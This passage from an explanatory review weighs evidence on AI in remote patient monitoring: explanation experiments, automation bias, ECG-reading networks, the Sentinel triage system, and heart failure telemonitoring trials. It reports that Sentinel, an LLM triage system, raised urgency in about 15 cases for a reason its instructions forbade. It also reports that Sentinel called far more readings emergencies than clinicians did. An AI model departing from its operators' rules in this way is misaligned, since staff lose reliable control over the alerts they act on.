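Disagreement between explanation methods also matters more in remote monitoring. An intensive care nurse can examine the whole patient, whichever factor the screen lists, but a remote nurse may use the explanation to choose her questions. If one method lists weight gain, she will probably ask about swollen ankles. If another lists low activity, she may ask whether the patient is tired or has left the watch in a drawer. Both explanations are plausible, but the choice of method affects what she finds out.

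Some clinicians may not open the explanation. One participant in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, would look at it only when the AI's risk estimate differed from their own. Clinicians who use explanations this way can't use them to catch a mistake they share with the model.

### Experiments on decisions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

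Explanations might help people notice such errors. In the best-known test, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays. Each clinician judged two cases without AI and six with a model's estimate of the likely causes. Three estimates came from a standard model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations.

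Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps on the X-ray, and for biased models they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, but the difference between those two losses could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). The heat maps had shown the fault, but clinicians had to realise that coloured bone meant the model was using age. A nurse would have the same difficulty interpreting a coloured pulse trace.

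Experiments since then have had mixed results. The strongest support for explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026). *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions, either alone or with output in one of three formats from GPT-4, a 2023 language model. The "matched cases" in the table are those on which the model was right in all three formats or wrong in all three.

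| What the radiologists saw | Gain in accuracy over no AI | Accuracy on matched cases | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 5.0 points | 89.6% | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, with short reasons | 2.5 points | 95.8% | 80.0% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 94.0% | 30.4% |

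Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Part of that gain probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned in steps and 75% when it gave a plain answer. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage over a plain answer on the matched cases, but it did in another analysis that adjusted for the model's errors. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed it about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a plain answer. Ranked lists did much worse, perhaps because listing several reasonable options makes the top one look well considered.

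Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, found that most of the improvement in clinicians' estimates came from seeing a model's prediction, not its explanation. Ten UK clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and then with an explanation that compared the image with parts of images from the training data. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation. The second drop was too small to distinguish from chance, and practice could also account for it because everyone did the stages in the same order.

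Explanations affected individual clinicians very differently, which the averages don't show. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's dropped from 97% to 69%. Some clinicians became less accurate. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit. Overall, clinicians' confidence rose slightly with explanations, but their trust in the model did not.

A study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 found that clinicians did best when they saw only the model's prediction, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. Explanations written by a language model raised people's confidence even when the model was wrong, and people often found vague reasons more convincing. People relied on the AI more when they saw an explanation before forming their own view.

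Some studies measure whether clinicians accept advice, which can be misleading. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions before and after seeing AI advice about blood products. Acceptance was higher when the advice came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with a SHAP chart. But an explanation improves judgement only if it raises the response to true alerts more than to false ones. Suppose nurses receive 100 alerts, of which 8 are true, and an explanation raises the share they act on from 50% to 75% for true and false alerts alike. They then reach 6 patients who need help instead of 4, but make 69 unnecessary calls instead of 46. Telling them to call more often could have the same effect.

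Designs that make the reader compare alternatives look more promising. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes two very small studies of such designs. In one, with 10 participants, showing evidence for and against a diagnosis improved accuracy and matched trust better to the AI's performance. In the other, with 16 participants, showing similar past cases improved accuracy. A plain warning may also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 students sorted tissue samples for an invented disease, and warning them that the AI could make mistakes reduced how much of its bias they picked up.

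None of these experiments used wearable or home sensor data. The closest is probably *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), in which intensive care doctors chose drug doses using tables and graphs of a patient's changing measurements. Nicolson and colleagues report no correlation between how useful those doctors found the explanations and how much the explanations influenced their doses.

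That result makes opinion surveys weak evidence, and much of the sensor research relies on them. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that explained reports on ECG beats increased their trust, but the researchers didn't test the cardiologists' decisions. *Interpretable and explainable artificial intelligence for wearable sensor-based fall risk assessment* reviewed 11 studies and left the usefulness of explanations in practice to future research.

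No trial in remote monitoring appears to have randomised the explanation itself. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes a suitable design for its own field, comparing a prediction alone, a prediction with an explanation, and a prediction with both an explanation and a measure of uncertainty. A monitoring programme could randomly assign nurses to these versions and include alerts already known to be false.

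### Reasons, validation and signals to check

Researchers disagree about whether clinicians need explanations at all. *Wearable Devices and Machine Learning in Cardiovascular Monitoring* argues that clinicians should be unwilling to start a patient on blood thinners because of a recommendation they can't question. Sleep technicians interviewed for *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks With Explanations* said that unless the AI gave explanations that followed their scoring manual, checking its work was no different from scoring the recording from scratch. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* warns that people may defer to an unexplained system because they assume its judgment is better than their own.

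Nicolson and colleagues cite research that recommends rigorous validation on patients from the original hospital and elsewhere as a more direct way to achieve the goals of explanations. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found that the AI's correctness and clinicians' existing attitudes had more consistent effects than explainability did.

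In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), developers building a tool that predicts cerebral palsy in infants expected to need SHAP, LIME or Grad-CAM, but a graph of the model's prediction for each five-second window was enough for the clinicians. For one infant, the tool predicted a 76% risk, and the clinicians considered the prediction but judged the risk to be low.

Validation can show how often a system's alerts are right across many patients, but not whether a particular patient has a loose patch. An explanation might reveal the loose patch, but the experiments give little reason to think that readers will reliably notice. Showing the signal itself is often better, though how much it helps depends on the kind of alert.

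An implanted heart monitor stores the ECG that triggered each alert. If the software reports atrial fibrillation, a clinician can check the ECG for irregular gaps between beats and decide whether the alert is correct without knowing why the software raised it. An explanation mainly saves time by marking where to look.

Being able to check the evidence doesn't remove automation bias. It affected the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, who had the mammogram in front of them, and Jabbour's clinicians, who had the X-ray. HospiMedica reports that the *Nature Medicine* findings favour making people commit to a first opinion before they see the AI's output. A clinic could do this by hiding the software's label until the clinician has read the trace. Alerts from watches that use light to detect an irregular pulse are harder to check, because the rhythm may be normal again by the time the patient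 takes an ECG.

A heart failure risk score predicts something that hasn't happened yet, so no single trace can confirm it. A nurse can ask the patient to step on the scale again or check that the watch is on properly, but the score could still be wrong even if all the readings are correct. The outcome may take days to appear. If a doctor changes the treatment and the patient stays well, nobody knows whether the alert was false or the treatment worked.

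This makes it hard to learn how far to trust the score. Eleven of Rahman's 14 clinicians said trust would come from repeated use, consistent performance and seeing how patients fared. People who read ECGs get that feedback within minutes, but those who act on risk scores may never get it. Explanations therefore matter more for scores, but evidence that they help is thin. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) describes a study in which British general practitioners saw a cancer risk score. The score changed how inclined they were to refer the patient 26% of the time, but reversed their decision only 3% of the time. In a follow-up study, a chart showing how much each feature contributed to the score did not raise trust or uptake.

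For a heart failure score, the most useful explanation is probably a list of items the nurse can check by phone, such as "weight up 2.1 kg since Monday, measured daily" and "steps down by half, watch worn all day". She can't tell from one patient whether these items justify a risk of 50%, so that has to be tested by validating the score.

### What patients at home see

Patients usually see much less than clinicians. They may get only a prompt to call, as in the Cincinnati programme, or a watch notification of an irregular pulse. Many people in the Apple Heart Study sought care after such a notification, but the study didn't test whether a better explanation would have changed what they did.

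Most experiments on patients' understanding study it indirectly. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* (2021), 80 students played patients using a simulated diagnostic AI. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026) asked people to imagine consulting a clinician who used AI. These studies focus on trust and satisfaction, which are different from knowing when to call for help.

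Abdelaal, Aupetit and colleagues, in *Exploring the Applications of Explainability in Wearable Data Analytics*, reviewed 25 papers published between 2018 and 2022 and found that few had evaluated explanations with users. They advise simple explanations for lay people and more detailed ones for professionals. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* says that patients need to know in plain language what the result means, how certain it is and whether it changes their options. It also says that messages to patients should keep the software's estimate separate from the clinician's recommendation.

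Simply worded explanations can mislead patients. The *Nature Medicine* study also asked people without medical training to judge pictures of skin lesions, DHInsights reports, and HospiMedica says clinicians resisted wrong advice better than they did. At home, the worst case may be false reassurance. A fluent message such as "your readings look stable because your pulse is normal" could persuade a breathless patient not to phone, even if the pulse reading came from a faulty sensor.

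A safer message would give the reading, a way to check it, and the symptoms that warrant a call whatever the sensor shows. For a heart failure patient, it might read: "Your weight is up 2 kg since Monday, which can mean your body is holding water. Please weigh yourself again without shoes or a coat. If your weight is still up, call the nurse today. If you are short of breath, call now, whatever the scale shows."

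Clinicians will still have to explain many alerts in person. The cardiologists in the study by She stressed the need to explain ECG results clearly to patients. In the German study, four of the 15 participants thought the SHAP chart could help in conversations with patients, and two had doubts.

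## How well does AI do the first review of the data?

Nurses and patients get messages only about readings picked out in the first review. In many programmes, technicians or nurses do this review with the help of simple software. Two studies have compared AI with people at this review. One tested DeepRhythmAI, a group of neural networks that reads long ECG recordings. The other tested Sentinel, the language-model system described earlier, which sorts single readings by urgency.

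### Two weeks of heartbeats

An ambulatory ECG records the heart for days or weeks through a device the patient wears. The heart beats 80,000 to 100,000 times a day, so a trained technician usually uses software to go through the recording and select episodes for the physician's report. Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, tested whether AI could replace the technician. The physician would then see only the episodes the software selected, and nobody would look at the rest of the recording.

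The study used recordings from 14,606 US patients who wore a monitor between 2016 and 2019, for 14 days on average. During normal care, 167 technicians had already read these recordings. DeepRhythmAI then analysed the same recordings, none of which were in its training data. One of its networks finds the heartbeats and marks unreadable stretches. Six others classify the beats. Three of these use the wider context, such as the trend in heart rate, and three use the fine detail of the trace. Another network checks apparent pauses. Because a loose electrode can make the trace look as if the heart has stopped, this network's training data included 11,670 strips with real pauses and 20,292 with noise or electrode faults.

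Experts could not re-read all 211,010 days of ECG, so the researchers took a sample. For each type of arrhythmia, a program searched recordings at random and extracted 34-second strips where the AI, the technician or both had reported it. For the critical types, the program stopped when it had 500 strips or had searched every recording. Panels of three experts, mostly cardiologists, then labelled every beat in 5,235 strips without knowing what the AI or the technician had reported. The researchers knew how many recordings the program had searched, so they could convert the panels' findings into errors per 1,000 patients.

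An arrhythmia counted as missed only if the AI or technician reading the recording found no episode of that type anywhere in it. The AI missed critical arrhythmias in 3.2 of every 1,000 patients, and the technicians missed them in 44.3.

| Critical arrhythmia | Missed by AI, per 1,000 patients | Missed by technicians, per 1,000 patients | AI reports that were true | Technician reports that were true |
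|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation, 30 seconds or more | 1.1 | 12.0 | 82% | 89% |
| Supraventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm from the upper heart), 30 seconds or more | 1.6 | 20.6 | 71% | 66% |
| Pause of 3.5 seconds or more | 0.0 | 5.6 | 66% | 91% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm from the lower heart), 10 seconds or more | 0.1 | 2.5 | 27% | 68% |
| Complete heart block | 0.3 | 3.8 | 51% | 76% |

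Nearly half of the technicians' misses were supraventricular tachycardia, which is rarely life-threatening, but they also missed more of every other type than the AI did. The gap widened with longer recordings. Technicians were about 8 times as likely as the AI to miss a critical arrhythmia in recordings of one or two days, and about 18 times as likely in recordings of eight days or more. Johnson and colleagues suggest that time pressure and the volume of data may explain part of this.

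The AI also raised more false alarms than the technicians, about 12 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 5. For 500 monitored patients, that is 6 a day instead of 2.5. These rates varied widely (interquartile range 6 to 74 for the AI and 2 to 153 for the technicians), so some clinics could see many more.

Over 14 days, the AI would produce about 100 extra false events per 1,000 patients and find a critical arrhythmia in about 41 more patients. A physician would therefore check about 2.4 extra false events for each additional patient found. In a "Behind the paper" post about the study, Johnson, Måneheim and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately designed the model this way because a physician can reject a false event, but a missed arrhythmia may never be found.

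The trade-off looks worse for ventricular tachycardia, because only about 3 in 11 of the AI's reports were correct. This rhythm can be fatal, so a physician can't put off reviewing a report, and each false one could lead to an urgent phone call.

### What the comparison leaves out

Arrhythmias that both the AI and the technicians missed never entered the study's sample, so the sensitivities of 98.6% for the AI and 80.3% for the technicians are probably too high. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 0.3% of critical arrhythmias (1.4% × 19.7%). But faint or noisy signals are hard for both to read, so the true share is probably higher. Counting these cases wouldn't change which did better.

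The study compared DeepRhythmAI alone with technicians using an older algorithm that relied on hand-designed features of the heartbeat. It didn't test technicians using DeepRhythmAI. Other companies do combine neural networks with technician review. In *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, a trial of screening by ECG patch, the manufacturer iRhythm runs a neural network over each recording, and its technicians review the candidate findings before a report goes out. This should remove some false findings, but technicians who check only the candidates can't find episodes that the network missed.

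Some details of the design favoured the technicians and others favoured the AI. The technicians knew each patient's age, sex and reason for monitoring, while the AI and the panels did not. But the panels worked on strips where the AI had already marked the heartbeat positions, although they could correct them. In the strips where technicians had missed an arrhythmia, 98% of the AI's marks matched those from the older software. All the recordings came from one type of monitor with two ECG leads, so the results may not apply to a single-lead patch or a watch.

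The Polish company Medicalgorithmics makes both the monitor and DeepRhythmAI. Three of its employees and one former employee are among the authors. The former employee and two of the current ones wrote the program that selected the strips. The company also supplied the technology, prepared the data, provided the statistical analyses and paid the lead researcher consulting fees. She designed the study before receiving the fees, and no company employee sat on the steering committee.

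### How Sentinel sorts a reading

DeepRhythmAI uses only the ECG signal. Sentinel, which Kim and colleagues built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, starts with one reading from a blood pressure cuff, oximeter or scale and searches the patient's record for anything that could explain it.

The model first receives the reading, the time and the patient's identifier. It always retrieves the patient's diagnoses, medicines, recent encounters with the health system, earlier vital signs and basic details such as age. It then chooses which of 16 other tools to use. It checked recent activity for 92% of readings, searched the clinical notes for 62% and opened records of phone calls for 50%. It made an average of 10 look-ups per reading, about 14 for those it classed as emergencies and 9 for those it dismissed.

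Next, the model writes out its reasoning and picks one of four levels: "emergency" (contact within 60 minutes), "urgent" (within 24 hours), "monitor" (review within 14 days) or "not an issue". Under its instructions, the model should not raise the level merely because nobody has contacted the patient recently, a chronic disease has long been uncontrolled, or the patient has many illnesses. The model also recommends a type of follow-up, such as fixing the equipment or educating the patient, but Kim and colleagues didn't evaluate these recommendations.

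In one example, most of the clinicians in the study rated a weight reading of 72.05 kg "not an issue". Sentinel found that the patient was 87, took diuretics (medicines that remove fluid) and had left hospital the day before. Her weight had been stable between about 67 and 69 kg until roughly two days earlier, and her blood oxygen was slightly low that day. Sentinel rated the weight reading urgent. Two physicians later reviewed the case, and one rated it urgent and the other an emergency.

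A fixed rule that flags a weight gain of more than 2 kg in two days would also have caught this patient. Checking the patient's record should help more with readings that cross a limit for a harmless reason, such as a high blood pressure that has been at the same level for months.

### Sentinel compared with simple rules

Kim and colleagues tested the system on 500 readings from 340 patients of AnsibleHealth, a US monitoring company. The patients had a mean age of 70 and a median of 19 recorded conditions. All the readings came from one weekday in 2026, and the system had access only to information available when each reading arrived. Three physicians and three nurse practitioners graded the readings without seeing the system's answers, and three of the six graded each reading.

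The researchers used the majority grade as the correct answer and left out 33 cases in which the three clinicians each chose a different level. They called a reading "actionable" if its level was emergency or urgent. This label records what the clinicians judged necessary, not whether anyone later changed the patient's care.

The study also compared Sentinel with two sets of rules. The fixed baseline combined 23 limits for blood pressure, oxygen and weight with a modified hospital early warning score. The adaptive baseline compared each reading with the patient's average over the past 30 days and raised the level as the difference grew.

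| Result on 467 readings | Sentinel | Fixed baseline | Adaptive baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for actionable readings | 88.5% (92 of 104) | 98.1% (102 of 104) | 18.3% (19 of 104) |
| Specificity | 85.7% | 59.2% | 93.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.9% | 40.8% | 46.3% |
| Readings flagged as actionable | 144 | 250 | 41 |

Sentinel raised 52 false alerts, compared with 148 for the fixed baseline, but it missed 12 actionable readings instead of 2. That is nearly 10 fewer false alerts for each additional reading missed. Whether Sentinel is the better choice depends on how serious the missed readings were and how well staff would keep up with the baseline's longer list of alerts.

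The fixed baseline was easy to beat. It marked as urgent any systolic pressure above 140 or any drop of 20 from the previous reading. The heart failure protocol described earlier doesn't raise an alert until systolic pressure goes above 200 or below 80. Wider limits would produce fewer alerts than this baseline but miss more, so the study can't show how Sentinel compares with well-chosen rules.

The adaptive baseline missed 11 of the 24 emergencies, rating them "not an issue". As personal baselines often do, it treated constantly abnormal readings as normal for that patient. It also automatically gave the "not an issue" rating to patients with fewer than 10 earlier readings, which may account for some of the misses.

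Sentinel's positive predictive value of 64% is high for remote monitoring, but it depends on the share of readings that are actionable, which was 22% in this test. If the share were 5%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a value of about 25%. The share may well be lower on other days, because Sentinel flagged 33% of these 500 readings as emergency or urgent but about 10% of a separate random sample of 100 that Kim and colleagues used to test its consistency.

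### Clinicians don't agree on what is urgent

On average, two clinicians gave the same reading the same level only 59.7% of the time. All three agreed on 214 of the 500 readings (42.8%). One clinician rated 0.8% of readings as emergencies, and another rated 16% as emergencies. When clinicians saw 20 readings again without warning, they graded 76% of them consistently on average, and the least consistent clinician graded 55% consistently.

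Sentinel matched individual clinicians 62.1% of the time, slightly more often than they matched each other. It also gave the same level on all five runs for 83 of 100 readings. But more than half of the readings were "not an issue", which it rated very consistently. It was least consistent on the urgent level, scoring 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

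Disagreement about urgency also occurs outside remote monitoring. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses chose the same urgency level as physicians for 53.1% of children in an emergency department. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, matched the physicians for 76.1% of children, and xAI's Grok 3 matched them for 47.0%. The study used the physicians' choices as the correct answers, though another group of physicians might have graded the children differently.

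Triage therefore has no agreed reference standard (an answer that everyone accepts as correct). Johnson's panels could measure a pause in the heartbeat on the trace and check whether it lasted 3.5 seconds. No such measurement shows whether a patient with an oxygen level of 87% needs a call within the hour or by tomorrow. That depends on the patient's history, how much risk the clinician accepts and what happens next. Kim and colleagues considered using patients' outcomes as the standard but judged this not feasible for isolated past readings.

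Sentinel's results depend on the standard used to judge them. When Kim and colleagues replaced the majority rating with the highest level any of the three clinicians had chosen, Sentinel's sensitivity fell from 88.5% to 80.0% and its specificity rose from 85.7% to 92.0%. Sentinel's ratings were the same in both calculations, but the second also included the 33 readings that had no majority.

The researchers tested each clinician against the other two who had graded the same reading, using only readings on which those two agreed, and tested Sentinel the same way. Sentinel identified 97.5% of emergencies, compared with 60.0% for the clinicians overall, and 90.9% of actionable readings, compared with 69.5%.

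The paper reports that Sentinel beat every clinician on both measures, but in its own results one nurse practitioner found 20 of the 21 actionable readings and Sentinel found 19. The nurse practitioner gave the emergency level to only one of eight emergencies. However, they missed only one actionable reading, so they must have rated at least six of the other seven emergencies urgent. They mostly agreed that these patients needed a call, but differed on how soon.

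The emergency comparison is also based on fewer cases than it seems. The 40 emergencies behind the 97.5% include repeats, because a reading that all three clinicians called an emergency counts three times. A majority of the clinicians called only 24 separate readings emergencies. Sentinel identified 23 of them, but with so few cases its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 99%.

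### Too many emergencies

Sentinel called 56 of the 467 readings emergencies, and the majority of clinicians agreed on 23 of them (41%). The published totals imply that the majority rated 23 or 24 of the other 33 urgent, so most of these patients needed a call anyway. But if staff are told to call more than twice as many patients within an hour as they consider necessary, they may start to treat emergency alerts as calls they can make later in the day.

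Across all four levels, Sentinel rated 105 readings higher than the majority did and 38 lower. Kim and colleagues asked two physicians to re-grade the 17 cases in which Sentinel's rating was at least two levels higher. One physician chose Sentinel's level or a higher one in 7 cases, and the other did so in 11. After discussion, they judged 11 cases justified and 6 "debatable", meaning that the right level lay between Sentinel's and the majority's. Kim and colleagues report no true overtriage, although the physicians thought Sentinel's rating was too high in the 6 debatable cases.

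While grading, these physicians could read Sentinel's full reasoning and see the original clinicians' grades. Seeing the reasoning first probably pulled them towards Sentinel's answer. The *Nature Medicine* study described earlier found that people relied on AI more when they saw an explanation before forming their own view. A fairer test would have had the physicians grade each case before seeing the reasoning, and would have mixed in cases where Sentinel and the clinicians agreed.

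The review also re-graded only Sentinel's apparent overratings, not the 38 readings that it had rated too low, including the 12 actionable ones that it missed. Re-grading often supported Sentinel's higher ratings, so re-grading the low ones might have shown how serious its misses were.

The researchers asked two language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which had made the ratings, to group the reasons for all 105 higher ratings. About 15 cases involved patients with several illnesses whom nobody had contacted for weeks, although the instructions forbade raising the level for that reason alone. Others involved large swings in blood pressure (25 cases) or a trend over several days that a single reading wouldn't show (20 cases). Most of the two physicians' disagreements with Sentinel were over alerts it had raised for normal readings, such as 121/75, because the patient's earlier readings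 had varied a lot.

### What a retrospective test can't show

Although Kim and colleagues describe Sentinel as already deployed, they ran this test on stored data, and its answers didn't guide anyone's care. The test therefore measured how often Sentinel agreed with clinicians, but not whether nurses would act on its alerts, how quickly they would phone, or whether patients would do better. Kim and colleagues plan a prospective study that would follow patients from the start and compare them with past patients.

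The clinicians' task also differed from ordinary work. They saw a prepared summary for each reading and could take as long as they liked, but their median times were only 7 to 28 seconds. A nurse responsible for a real patient might look further or phone before deciding. Some of Sentinel's lead may come from the difference between a quick grading exercise and a full search of the record.

The researchers didn't check for differences by age, sex, race or severity of illness. This matters because 39% of the readings came from pulse oximeters, which can read too high on darker skin. A model that treats such a reading as accurate would repeat the error, however carefully it searched the record.

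AnsibleHealth paid for the study, built Sentinel and supplied the patients' data. All 11 authors list the company as an affiliation, including the six clinicians whose grades served as the reference standard. The clinicians graded without seeing Sentinel's answers, which limits how much their affiliation could bias the comparison. Still, a test at another organisation, with clinicians who have no stake in the product, would be much stronger evidence.

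### Later tests and continuous data

Cuffs, oximeters and scales produce only a few readings a day, so Sentinel can examine each one at length. A glucose sensor produces 288. At 34 cents and 94.5 seconds per reading, examining them all would cost about $98 and take about seven and a half hours of processing per patient every day. A system for continuous data would need a smaller program to select the few stretches to examine at length.

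Such programs already exist for heart rhythm. In *A Deep Neural Network for Interpreting Wearable Electrocardiogram Data in Atrial Fibrillation*, Rantula, Lipponen and colleagues (2026) tested one on 116 people in a Finnish emergency department who were waiting for treatment to restore a normal rhythm. Each wore a consumer chest strap, and a standard ECG recorder provided the comparison. Because the network was trained on recordings with several leads, the researchers copied the strap's single trace into all of the network's three inputs. The network labelled each 10-second segment as an abnormal rhythm, another rhythm or unreadable, and the software then ignored abnormal episodes shorter than 30 seconds.

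Over 466 hours, the network detected 91.9% of the time that patients spent in atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm. It wrongly flagged less than 1% of the remaining time. It found 96.2% of the fibrillation but only 55.8% of the flutter. The heartbeat in flutter is often regular, so a single trace can look like a normal rhythm. Only 17 patients had flutter, so that figure is uncertain, but a programme that relied on the strap would probably miss much of the flutter.

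Rantula and colleagues recruited patients prospectively but ran the network only after the recordings were complete. The patients wore the strap for about four hours in hospital care, and all of them had one of the two rhythms at the start. The test therefore can't show how the system would perform over weeks at home among people who mostly have a normal rhythm. The researchers excluded people with a body mass index of 35 or more because the strap might not fit, and they lost data to technical problems for 11 of the 127 people they recruited.

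The filters for implanted heart monitors are further into routine use. In the prospective study of an implanted monitor described earlier, an added AI filter removed 72.6% of the false atrial fibrillation episodes and kept all the true ones. The filter in Scotland is used in routine care, but Alexander and colleagues counted alerts and did not assess patient outcomes.

*A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification* extends the idea to pacemakers and defibrillators, which have lacked such filters. Its network leaves uncertain cases to people. Accepting only predictions to which the network gave a probability above 95% would have cut review work by 92% on recordings from a French hospital, without missing a true arrhythmia. The developers consider the network ready for real-world evaluation, which would show whether those probabilities are accurate on other hospitals'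 recordings.

Tests of AI in live care are still small. *Conversational AI for remote monitoring in heart failure* (2026) describes a system that phoned 86 outpatients every week and asked about symptoms and vital signs. Heart failure nurses reviewed the resulting alerts and decided what to do. The researchers didn't assign patients to the system at random, so differences between these patients and the comparison group could have causes other than the system.

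Another pilot, reported in Cardiovascular Business' *AI turns wearable device data into actionable insights for heart failure patients*, combined data from consumer devices that 71 patients already owned. It covered more than 108 patient-years, far longer than the chest-strap study. But it was a single-centre observational study that aimed to show the approach was feasible.

Language models have begun to work on continuous data as well. *VitalAgent* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about a person's wearable data and also watches the data for problems without being asked. Its developers built their own benchmark for both tasks, so the results don't yet show how it would perform in a clinic. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026), a review of such agents across medicine, found that most of the evidence came from technical tests, prototypes and conceptual work, with little prospective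 evaluation in routine care.

The German heart failure researchers behind TIM-HF2 are now studying AI for the first review. *An artificial intelligence (AI)-based approach to post-hoc vital signs processing* (2026) describes the design of TIM-HF3, which starts from the observation that much of the data patients send every day is clinically unremarkable. Applying AI to the readings afterwards could show how many it might have set aside, and which important ones it would have set aside by mistake.

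## Does remote monitoring with automated alerts improve patients' health?

An alert can match a clinician's judgement and still not help the patient, because nobody acts on it in time or the treatment doesn't work. To learn whether monitoring keeps people alive or out of hospital, researchers have to compare monitored patients with similar patients who receive ordinary care. Most large trials of this kind study heart failure, in which the heart cannot keep up with the body's needs and fluid collects in the lungs and legs. The fluid often builds up over days, so if monitoring detects it early, a few extra diuretic tablets might prevent a hospital stay.

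### Four large trials

Most of the debate is about four trials that enrolled patients between 2006 and 2017. Each hazard ratio in the table is the rate of events with monitoring divided by the rate without it, so 0.70 means a 30% lower rate.

| Trial | Patients | Who answered the alerts | Main outcome, monitoring compared with usual care | Deaths, monitoring compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
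| Tele-HF (US) | 1,653, in hospital with heart failure in the past 30 days | The patient's own cardiology practice, on weekdays | Readmission or death within 180 days: 52.3% and 51.5% | 11.1% and 11.4% |
| BEAT-HF (California) | 1,437, leaving hospital | Nurses in a central call centre | Readmission within 180 days: 50.8% and 49.2% | 14.0% and 15.8% |
| TIM-HF (Germany) | 710, stable | Physician-led telemedical centres, day and night | Death: hazard ratio 0.97 | The main outcome |
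| TIM-HF2 (Germany) | 1,538, in hospital with heart failure in the past year | A physician-led telemedical centre, day and night | Days lost to death or unplanned cardiovascular admission: 4.88% and 6.64% | 7.9 and 11.3 per 100 patient-years: hazard ratio 0.70 |

*Telemonitoring in Patients with Heart Failure* (Chaudhry, Mattera and colleagues, 2010) reports the results of the Tele-HF trial. Patients phoned an automated line every day and used the keypad to answer questions about their symptoms and weight. Certain answers raised an alert, and staff then had to contact the patient and record the action taken. Monitoring made no difference to readmissions for heart failure (27.5% with monitoring and 27.0% without) or to days in hospital.

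BEAT-HF was designed to address Tele-HF's weaknesses. In *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring After Discharge of Hospitalized Patients*, Ong, Romano and colleagues (2016) report that patients received lessons from a nurse before discharge, nine scheduled coaching calls, and devices that sent their weight, blood pressure, heart rate and answers to three symptom questions every day. If a reading crossed a limit, a call-centre nurse phoned the patient. The programme did not reduce readmissions. Ong and colleagues also report better quality of life with monitoring, but their text and results table are inconsistent about which group scored better.

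The remotely monitored patients in the TIM-HF trial sent in ECG, blood pressure and weight readings. *Impact of remote telemedical management on mortality and hospitalizations in ambulatory patients* reports that, over a median of 26 months, remote management made no significant difference to deaths or to the combination of cardiovascular death and heart failure admission.

TIM-HF2 is the exception. Its patients sent the same measurements, plus blood oxygen and a rating of their own health. The main outcome was the share of days lost to death or unplanned cardiovascular admission. *Efficacy of telemedical interventional management in patients with heart failure (TIM-HF2)* (2018) reports 17.8 days lost a year with monitoring and 24.2 without. Death from any cause was a key secondary outcome. The fall in cardiovascular deaths alone was not statistically significant.

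The two results are closely linked, because every day of planned follow-up after a patient's death counted as lost. *Mortality and morbidity 1 year after stopping a remote patient management intervention* (Koehler, Koehler and colleagues, 2019) reports 57 deaths with monitoring and 85 without during the main trial. If those deaths were spread evenly over the year, the difference between the groups would account for almost the whole gap in days lost. So TIM-HF2 is mainly evidence about survival, and much weaker evidence that monitoring keeps people out of hospital.

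Based on the death rates, about 29 patients would need monitoring for a year to prevent one death, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to more than 200. The result for days lost only just reached significance (p = 0.046). In addition, 31 patients assigned to monitoring withdrew before they started, compared with 2 in usual care, and the analysis left them out. If the sickest patients were the most likely to refuse daily measurements, leaving them out would have made the monitored group look slightly healthier than it should.

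### Did a flood of alerts sink the early trials?

Kim and colleagues, who built the Sentinel triage system, argue that unfiltered data overwhelmed staff in the three neutral trials they cite, Tele-HF, BEAT-HF and TIM-HF. If they are right, software that filters readings could produce the benefit those trials didn't find. The published alert counts don't support their explanation well.

| Trial | Average alerts per monitored patient, over about six months | Readmissions |
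|---|---|---|
| Tele-HF | 35 | No fewer |
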